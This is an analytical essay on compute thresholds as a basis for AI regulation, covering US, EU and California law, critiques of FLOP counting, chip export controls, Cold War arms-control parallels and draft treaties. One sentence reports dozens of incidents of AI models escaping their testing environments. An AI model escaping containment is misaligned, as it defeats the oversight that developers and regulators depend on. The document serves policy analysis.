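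The two methods agree only if everyone counts the same work. Training begins with pre-training, a long stage in which the model learns to predict text, and continues with post-training, everything developers do afterwards to make the model more useful. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that there is no agreed standard and that most estimates include only the final pre-training run. The preamble to the EU Act also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training text. Heim and Koessler preferred to count pre-training alone. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent and that, apart from one small robotics model, the most they knew of was 14 per cent. Because training compute was growing about fourfold a year, they thought the exact method of counting hardly mattered.

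### Where the two lines came from

The 10^26 FLOP threshold first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required the commerce secretary to define which models developers had to report and to keep the definition up to date, with 10^26 as the interim threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. No model on the market had crossed the higher threshold. The interim threshold was still in place when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

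By then California's legislature had used the figure in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and again in SB 53, which he signed the following year. New York and Illinois have since adopted it, and a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, uses it too. The Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 survey of these laws, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for any of the definitions. Legislators seem to have copied the figure without first doing the research that Kaplow's careful rule-maker would do.

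The European line dates from the negotiations that produced the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a line at 10^25 took in the strongest models already on sale. The American line, ten times higher, applied to models that nobody had released yet. The two also had somewhat different consequences:

| Law | Compute line | Main duties above it |
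|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Notify the government, report on security, share results of safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency duties, with the strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue |

None of these rules bans a model for exceeding the compute threshold. They are also weak evidence that emergencies drive officials towards numbers, because the executive order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release and the EU had been working on its Act since 2021.

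### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure available for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They start from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because more people will rely on it.

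Prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills improve unevenly. The Institute for Law & AI's article gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Smaller versions could barely add or multiply, and then performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator who knew the compute figure would have expected a better model but could not have predicted the jump in arithmetic.

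The strongest argument for using training compute is probably that developers know roughly how much a model will need before they begin training it. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists, or count its users until it is released. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer who uses less to stay under a threshold will usually get a weaker model if its methods stay the same, and the company that owns the chips can check the amount the developer reports. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

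Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They want it to trigger notification and testing, and the developer's further obligations to depend on the test results. A precautionary restriction could be based on compute alone, provided that officials can lift it if it proves unnecessary.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of the same two-stage scheme, argues that regulating models by their actual capabilities would mean testing every model unless some filter is applied first. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them above the compute threshold, and a full set of tests costs $500,000 per model. Testing the ten costs $5 million and testing them all costs $500 million, most of it spent by companies whose models could not plausibly help anyone build a weapon. The article also argues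 that the other filters critics have proposed, such as the number of users or the amount spent, track performance less well, and that many of them are available only after release.

This argument is persuasive, but it only works if the second stage, testing, happens. Testing needs staff, methods and access to the models, which a government with four days to act may not have. Such a government would be tempted to rely on the filter alone and treat every model below 10^26 operations as safe, a use the filter's defenders explicitly reject.

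### Ball's objection from Scott

Dean Ball uses Scott's idea of legibility to argue against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, which he published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in 2024. He says that generative AI caught the federal government off guard, and that compute thresholds were the quickest way to give it the legibility it needed. His complaint is that compute won't stay a useful measure for long. He doesn't treat legibility itself as a fault. His example from Scott is how the French state replaced countless local measures with standard units such as the kilogram, and he takes Scott's point to be that states will do this kind of thing whether or not it is wise.

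Ball contrasts compute thresholds in AI laws with the Dodd-Frank Act's size threshold for banks. A bank generally wants to grow, so a size threshold works against its ordinary ambitions. But compute is a cost, so an AI developer wants to spend less on it even without a law. Compute thresholds, he writes, "swim against the current of AI development", and they give developers another reason to economise.

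New York Community Bancorp stayed under a regulatory threshold by holding its assets just below $50 billion, but it gave up growth to do so. A developer that gets under a compute threshold by training more efficiently saves money, so it has reason to use less compute whether or not it is trying to avoid the rule.

Some of Ball's evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one eighteenth of the parameters. But parameters are only one factor in the formula, and a model with one eighteenth as many takes the same compute to train if it is trained on 18 times as much text. Developers do train small models for a long time, because they are cheap to run. Ball also mentions a rumour that OpenAI shrank GPT-4 by 80 to 90 per cent after launch, but this too concerns the cost of running a model rather than the compute used to train it.

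According to Ball, if officials keep raising a compute threshold to match the frontier, it will cover a few large companies that he thinks already take safety seriously, while smaller developers reach the same capabilities soon afterwards. If officials leave it at 10^26, he expects it to cover much of the industry eventually. He would keep some reporting at the frontier and otherwise rely on existing law, technical standards and better safety testing. He also pointed to the lack of manifest harm from advanced systems. That was a fair point in 2024, but it is harder to make now that *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of incidents of models escaping their testing environments.

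A compute threshold that follows the frontier can provide early warning of dangerous capabilities. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article, seeing such a capability first at a few large developers gives everyone else time to prepare defences before it spreads. The threshold cannot stop the spread, and Ball is right that officials who expect it to will be disappointed.

Hooker (2024) makes a more sweeping criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Sara Hooker then led the research lab at Cohere, which competes by making smaller models, so she had a stake in the question as well as expertise. No deployed model met the American criterion at the time, which to her showed that the order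 rested on a belief about future models rather than on evidence of harm from existing ones.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. They are probably right about the American threshold, above which developers were asked to report and test, because a warning system has to be in place before the danger appears. But a threshold works as a filter only if dangerous models are much more common above it than below it, and Hooker's doubts apply directly to that assumption. Settling the question would require testing models below the threshold.

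### Work that the count leaves out

Evidence for Hooker's argument has grown since 2024. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to a 2025 article by the research group Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Developers have since put much more effort into reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers.

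OpenAI's o1 shows the effect. On its high-effort setting, it scored 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o, and 95 per cent against 50 on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was built on GPT-4o with additional training that used less than 10 per cent of the original pre-training compute. Adding 10 per cent to the 3.6 × 10^25 model in the earlier example would raise its total to about 4.0 × 10^25, which would cross no legal threshold. Part of o1's improvement came from letting it think for longer when it was used, rather than from training. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar jump from training R1-Zero, which went from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition after additional training that used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

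Heim and Koessler left post-training out of the count partly because it used little compute, but that reason has weakened. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, a stage that starts at 10 per cent of pre-training compute matches it within months, after which growth has to slow because the developer's total budget limits it. Counting all the stages, as the EU does, fixes the omission, but the total still weights every FLOP equally, even though one FLOP of reasoning training can add far more capability than one FLOP of pre-training.

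Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", causes a different problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Suppose a teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and its student took 3 × 10^25. California's threshold would cover only the teacher, even if the student were nearly as capable. If one company made both, the regulator would at least know whom to ask, but a developer who trained a student on answers collected from someone else's model might not appear in any register. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed the provision in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording.

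Developers also use compute for generating artificial training text and for reward models, which are separate programs that grade a model's answers during training. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the text took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The EU counts this compute, but the American order did not. According to Epoch AI, existing rules leave out reward models.

Computation after training is the hardest case for a training-compute threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains that a model can do work that would otherwise require a bigger model by trying a problem many times or reasoning about it for longer. He suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that uses more computation while running. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP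 would fall far below both thresholds. Ansari also lists three ways to stay under a threshold from earlier research, which are fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model after it has been trained. Companies do most of these things to save money, so the threshold usually becomes less accurate as a side effect rather than through deliberate evasion.

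Counting the compute used to run a model, as well as to train it, would not measure danger much better. A popular chatbot can use far more compute answering its users than it took to train, so the total would mostly reflect popularity. Ten million people asking for recipes could use more compute than one person who leaves a model working for a week on how to make a virus more contagious.

Neither Epoch AI nor Ansari concludes that governments should stop measuring training compute. Epoch AI argues that the strongest capabilities will probably continue to appear where developers spend the most, and Ansari would keep training compute as a preliminary screen.

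### How quickly a fixed line loses its meaning

Even if none of these newer methods existed, better algorithms would wear a fixed threshold down. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r every year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

t = log 10 / log r

With r = 3, t is 1 / 0.477, or about 2.1 years. What took 10^26 FLOP at the start then takes 10^25. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

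| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to halve | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1 year |

The Institute for Law & AI's article cites research that fits the second row. In that research, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, for both image classifiers and language models. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have taken about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

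That research predates most reasoning training, so it is an unreliable guide to 2026. The rate may well be higher now. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of the compute behind large models on the forum LessWrong, guesses that improvements that became available during 2026 were worth about a factor of three on their own. He was commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a short discussion of figures Anthropic had just released.

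Regulators could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, an option missing from Ball's two futures. But holding capability constant at the nine-month rate means cutting the threshold from 10^25 FLOP to 4 × 10^24 after one year and to about 6 × 10^23 after three. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours and costs roughly $14 million. At the same prices, 6 × 10^23 FLOP costs less than $1 million, which a university department might spend. Heim and Koessler say it is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Efficiency is a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include a growing number of small developers crossing it and evidence that models above it are harmless.

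### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

The figures discussed on LessWrong came from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect. In early December 2026 he wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). As backslashN noted, McCandlish later clarified that the figures included post-training.

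That detail matters because California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind most reasoning training. By that count, most of the year's Claude models fell outside the state's definition of a frontier model. Nesov observed that because McCandlish said only "most", the strongest ones, the Mythos and Fable models and perhaps Opus 5.5, could still be above the threshold. If at least one is, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law, though duties tied to each frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones.

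The episode also qualifies the claim that outsiders can check compute. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and after the disclosure he halved his estimate of the hardware involved. He was working from prices and public hints, while Heim and Koessler have in mind cloud companies with usage records. Checking those records requires a right to see them. Part of Nesov's uncertainty was about the unit. Chips can do several times as many operations in the same time if they use shorter, less precise numbers, and a legal threshold that counts operations treats precise and less precise ones alike.

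The disclosure struck backslashN as very bad news for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon be trainable on clusters too small to be monitored. Nesov was less alarmed, arguing that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

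Anthropic had already been arguing for a lower compute threshold. In June 2026 it published proposals that would let governments block risky models, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. By October, a bill it had drafted was circulating in Congress, aimed at large developers and with the threshold set at 10^25 FLOP. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic soon promised to revise it for that reason, not because of the threshold, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

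David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that smaller firms would bear costs that rich laboratories could easily absorb. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about a hundred times the proposed threshold.

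McCandlish's statement a few days later undercut the hundredfold gap. Most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26, and possibly below 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would miss most of what one of the leading developers released in 2026, so 10^25 is a much better fit if the aim is to have the strongest models examined. Anthropic gains from making that point while it promotes a 10^25 threshold, and it has an interest in rules that it can afford more easily than its rivals can.

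Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to the future. A small startup can't afford a training run of around $14 million, but a well-funded one can, and the price of computing keeps falling. His objection, though, is about who has to pay for compliance, and legislators can address that separately from deciding which models are powerful.

### Repairs written into law

The EU Act has the most flexible arrangement. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. This is a sensible way to handle over-inclusion, because the developer has both the evidence and a reason to produce it. The developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no similar reason to come forward. The European Commission can still designate such a model, using criteria such as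 benchmark results and number of users, but it has to learn about the model first.

The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, and the Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as grounds for doing so. But the underlying definition compares models with the most advanced ones of the day. A model that could help somebody attack a power grid in 2026 will no longer be among the most advanced in 2029, yet it will be just as able to help with the attack unless the grid's defences have improved. Raising the threshold to keep up with the most advanced models would exempt the older model from the rules.

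California has twice considered letting officials adjust its definitions, but neither proposal became law. Under the vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators removed that provision to reduce opposition and at the same time raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis. SB 53 now provides only for a yearly review that ends in recommendations to the legislature. If lawmakers need a year to act on a review, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, the new threshold will be well out of date when it takes effect.

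Revenue tests address much of Sacks's complaint, since a firm with sales of $20 million escapes California's strictest duties however large its model. But they also exempt well-funded companies with little or no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without selling any product. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, tries to close this gap by also listing a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, research spending above $500 million a year and more than 500 AI staff. These measures are also countable, and accountants have long experience of checking most of them.

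In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's errors in predicting text after pretraining. A more efficient method lowers the loss even when the compute stays the same, so a limit on loss would not loosen as algorithms improve, the way a compute limit does. But Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Developers would also have to measure loss on the same text to get comparable figures, and a cloud company could not calculate it from its chip records.

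Regulating the developer as a whole, one of the options Epoch AI suggests, avoids several of these problems. Once a company is covered, the rules can apply to its distilled models, its reasoning training and whatever it runs internally, without anyone adding up the FLOP for each. California's version is narrower because its revenue test applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A rich developer that reached the frontier with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would not be covered. A test based on research spending would cover that developer, but not a small group that had copied a powerful model for a few hundred thousand dollars. For such a group, the only remaining triggers for regulation are what its model can do and how people use it.

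## Chips, computing clusters and model counts

Officials who doubt the value of training compute as a measure could count chips instead, since even a group that has copied a powerful model needs chips to run it. They could also count models. The number of chips indicates how much computing their owner could do, and the number of models indicates how many products an inspector would have to examine, but neither shows what people use the chips or models for.

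### Capacity and use

Advanced chips appeal to regulators mainly because so few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares them with the equipment that states control to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Each type of that equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies. Chip makers know their customers, customs offices record shipments, and an inspector can count the chips in a building. A large cluster, in which thousands of chips are wired together to work on one task, also needs cooling and a power supply that are hard to hide.

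But the size of a cluster is a measure of capacity. President Biden's revoked order asked for reports on clusters with a top speed above 10^20 operations a second and fast internal connections. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that speed. If they ran at 40 per cent of it, the time they would need to perform 10^26 FLOP is:

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The owner could instead use the chips that month to answer questions from millions of customers or simulate the climate, and the chip count would be the same.

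In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting what chips do. Some already work. Cloud companies' billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long, and electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, though not what it is computing. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it on people who disguise their work.

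Even when nobody disguises a training run, software that is 95 per cent accurate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them AI training runs, and the software is wrong about 5 per cent of each kind. It will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct.

Meters built into the chips would give better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. A government acting this month would have to rely on sales records, bills and visits.

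### What counts as one model

Suppose a company trains one large model, distils two smaller ones from it, and sells each of the three in chat and coding versions. It releases four updates of each product in a year. A regulator could truthfully record one large training run, three models, six products or 24 releases. Customers who fine-tune copies could add thousands more.

Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. This threshold keeps the register short, but the training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably fell well below it, so a model can become much more capable without getting a new entry.

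Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts new training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was built on V3, count as one. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in its data was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. It extrapolated recent trends to project about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. With different assumptions about investment and competition, the figure for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80. The projection covers only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many citations. Of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, only 156 were notable, so an agency with a threshold far below the frontier would have to deal with many more models than the projection suggests.

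The start of 2027 is weeks away, and outsiders cannot check the projection well because the leading developers mostly keep their training compute secret. McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests a count towards the lower end of the range, but it covers only one company. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a separate forecast from 2025, projects between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

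An agency can use such forecasts to plan its work. At $500,000 a model, testing 30 models would cost $15 million and testing 200 would cost $100 million. The number of models is a much worse measure of danger than training compute, because ten weak models may matter less than one strong one, and a company can run thousands of copies of a single model at once.

### The supercomputer limits

The United States has tried before to control computing power by a number. From the early 1990s it required licences to export computers above a certain speed, because a foreign military might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. The unit was a million theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a history written for Congress, and the LawAI article on misspecified rules between them give this sequence:

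| Year | Limit in MTOPS (from 1996, for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia) |
|---|---|
| 1991 or 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* dates the first limit to 1991 and places the increase to 85,000 in 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson give 1992 and January 2001. The title of the rule that carried out the increase, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), supports the January 2001 date.

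The limit thus doubled roughly once a year for a decade, because American companies could not otherwise have kept selling ordinary computers abroad. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the original definition of a supercomputer. But the military uses did not require more computing power as computers became faster. According to an anecdote that McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS machine, a level the limit had passed by 1994.

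Raising the limit also did nothing to stop people from linking ordinary machines together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, called the system ineffective for this reason. By May 1999, clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, compared with the single-machine limit of 28,000 that President Clinton announced fifteen months later. The auditors printed a photograph of one such cluster at a research centre in India, which was subject to the stricter limits. However, officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told them that a cluster is harder to operate than to build, because staff have to do by hand much of what a supercomputer's software does. The control still caused foreign buyers some trouble, but it no longer kept the computing power from them.

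In January 2001, Clinton came to favour ending the controls, saying that no meaningful standard existed. He kept them because a 1997 defence act required them and specified the old measure. McLoughlin and Fergusson also record the argument that this measure gave exporters and officials a common language, and that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. The measure stayed in use until 2006, about seven years after clusters had made it outdated.

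The replacement counted only high-precision arithmetic and gave different weights to two kinds of processor. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, were common in specialised supercomputers and rare in ordinary ones. In trillions of operations a second, the formula was:

adjusted performance = 0.9 × vector speed + 0.3 × other speed

With the limit at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary cluster above 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the new level took account of clusters the Chinese had already built. In other words, officials stopped trying to control ordinary hardware and concentrated on the special machines they still could. Others had suggested counting processors, but the bureau found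 "definitional problems" in that and every other alternative, even though processors seem easy to count.

The 2006 formula would also be a poor guide to AI. AI training now relies mostly on low-precision arithmetic, which the formula left out because the bureau thought counting it exaggerated a machine's scientific value. An H100 can do roughly fifteen times as many low-precision operations per second as operations of the kind the formula counted.

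### Chips built to fit the rule

American controls on AI chips began in August 2022, when the Commerce Department wrote to Nvidia and its competitor AMD that they needed licences to sell certain named products to China. The general rule that followed in October replaced the names with two numerical thresholds, and it covered a chip only if it reached both. The first threshold was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 scored just above this, at 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second threshold was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

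Nvidia then made the A800, which kept the A100's score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a similar version of the H100. Both were legal to sell in China. The rule used the data exchange rate as a proxy for a chip's usefulness in a large cluster, and Nvidia lowered the rate without making the chips much less useful. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia openly gamed the rule while obeying the law as written.

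In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance per unit of chip area, making it harder to get round the score with smaller chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, exporters also had to notify the government about certain chips just below the threshold, so officials could watch for redesigned products in that range. The law firm says the rule took effect on 17 November, a month after its publication. The LawAI article says it took effect within a week, probably because the department wrote to Nvidia on 23 October and applied the new licence requirement to the company's main chips at once.

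In both years, a letter to a named company took effect before the general rule did. That fits the suggestion that officials start with names and turn to numbers when they have to treat everybody alike, though the evidence comes from only one agency and one industry.

The next redesign, the H20, scored about half the limit but had fast memory, which is valuable for running models. The government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence for this chip too, then reversed that decision in the summer. Under a January 2026 rule, officials consider sales of some stronger chips to China case by case. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the conditions as a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 and a score of about 15,800, more than three times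 the score that required a licence in 2022.

Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the responsible bureau pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Improvements in chips since 2022 are a reason to raise a limit, but selling them was also a commercial and diplomatic choice. A number in a rule reflects such choices as well as technical judgements, and a reader cannot distinguish them from the number alone.

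The most recent changes concern who uses the chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced processor could still rent time on one abroad, so a chip's location did not show who was using it. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that its licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered. A Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary therefore also needs a licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

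On 16 November 2026 the department issued a further rule without advance notice or public comment. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. It also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the rule's stated aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the restrictions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that it took effect three days later.

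The rule appeared in the week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid questions about a Chinese business associate. It runs to 132 pages, so officials had probably been drafting it for much longer, and the scandal may only have hurried its release. Performance scores still decide which chips count as advanced. But a customs officer cannot tell who owns a customer by examining a chip, and the five countries were listed because the commerce secretary judged that chips sent there were at high risk of diversion. The rule added names and investigations to the performance scores that officials already used.

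### Limits that rivals can check

An official choosing a domestic rule may prefer a number because it is convenient. Two rival states negotiating a treaty have a stronger reason to prefer one, because neither will accept a limit unless it can tell whether the other is cheating. Without a crude count, they may reach no agreement.

In May 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The launchers were silos on land and tubes in submarines. Neither side would have foreign inspectors on its territory, but each had satellites that could photograph a silo or submarine under construction. The agreement forbade both sides to interfere with those satellites or hide launchers from them.

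Warheads destroy cities, but a satellite cannot see how many of them a missile carries. In 1970 the United States began to deploy a land-based missile with three warheads, and in 1971 a submarine missile that usually carried about ten. Both the United States and the Soviet Union kept within the launcher limits while their stocks of strategic weapons grew. By rough American estimates that include bombs on aircraft, the American stock rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979, and the Soviet stock from about 2,500 to 5,000.

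The American programme to develop these missiles began in the 1960s, mainly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and not to evade the treaty. Once launchers were scarce, however, adding warheads to each became the obvious way to expand an arsenal.

Negotiators had discussed banning multiple warheads in 1970. The American proposal required on-site inspections, which Moscow refused. Moscow proposed banning production but not testing, and Washington could not have verified a production ban. Both governments seem to have given up the better measure because they could not verify it, but each may have been glad that the other's offer was unacceptable, since the United States was ahead in this technology and the Soviet Union wanted to catch up.

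Later treaties came closer to counting warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying them, because each side could observe the other's test flights. A 1991 treaty added regular inspections. Under the New START treaty of 2010, almost forty years after the 1972 limit on silos, inspectors counted the actual warheads on missiles they selected. The 1972 limit stopped the building of silos and gave both governments practice in checking each other, although destructive power continued to grow.

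Chips are harder to count than missile silos because they can be moved and can be rented by the hour from another country. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what is in its racks.

### Drafts of an AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published the most detailed draft in November 2025. The draft would start with an agreement between the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and additional training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Developers could train models under supervision between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor it.

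If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, sixteen of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. An owner who stayed just below the cluster limit would therefore need too long to break the training limit for it to be useful. Someone could still break it by combining many small clusters, much as buyers in the 1990s combined ordinary computers, so the draft also calls for states to track chips from the factory onwards.

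The draft's limit is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and far stricter than any domestic threshold. MIRI wants a margin for better algorithms. If the compute needed kept halving every nine months, developers could come close to GPT-4 within the limit after three years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient, and the measurable limit on compute would remain effective only as long as that ban held. Satellites and meters can't detect ideas, so inspectors would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to enforce the ban.

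In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a framework for a worldwide pause but do not draft a treaty. They rejected tests of dangerous capabilities as the trigger because these cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. They also thought measures such as memory speed were too complex and variable for a clear trigger. They would still use broad tests of ability to decide when to lower the FLOP limit. If a new model needed only half the compute to match an older one, for example, the limit would come down.

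Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would use access to the best chips as a reward. Only states whose regulation of advanced AI had passed international inspection could import them. Governments would first have to give each chip an identity number and keep a register of owners.

| Proposal | What it counts | Level | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | FLOP per training run; chips per cluster | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; monitoring above 16 H100s | Rivals can verify it, with a margin for better algorithms |
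| Al Ramiah and colleagues | FLOP, cluster speed, chips made and sold | 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 operations a second, as examples | Objective, and available before training ends |
| Belfield | The newest chips, individually registered | No fixed number of chips | Few makers, and states want to import them |

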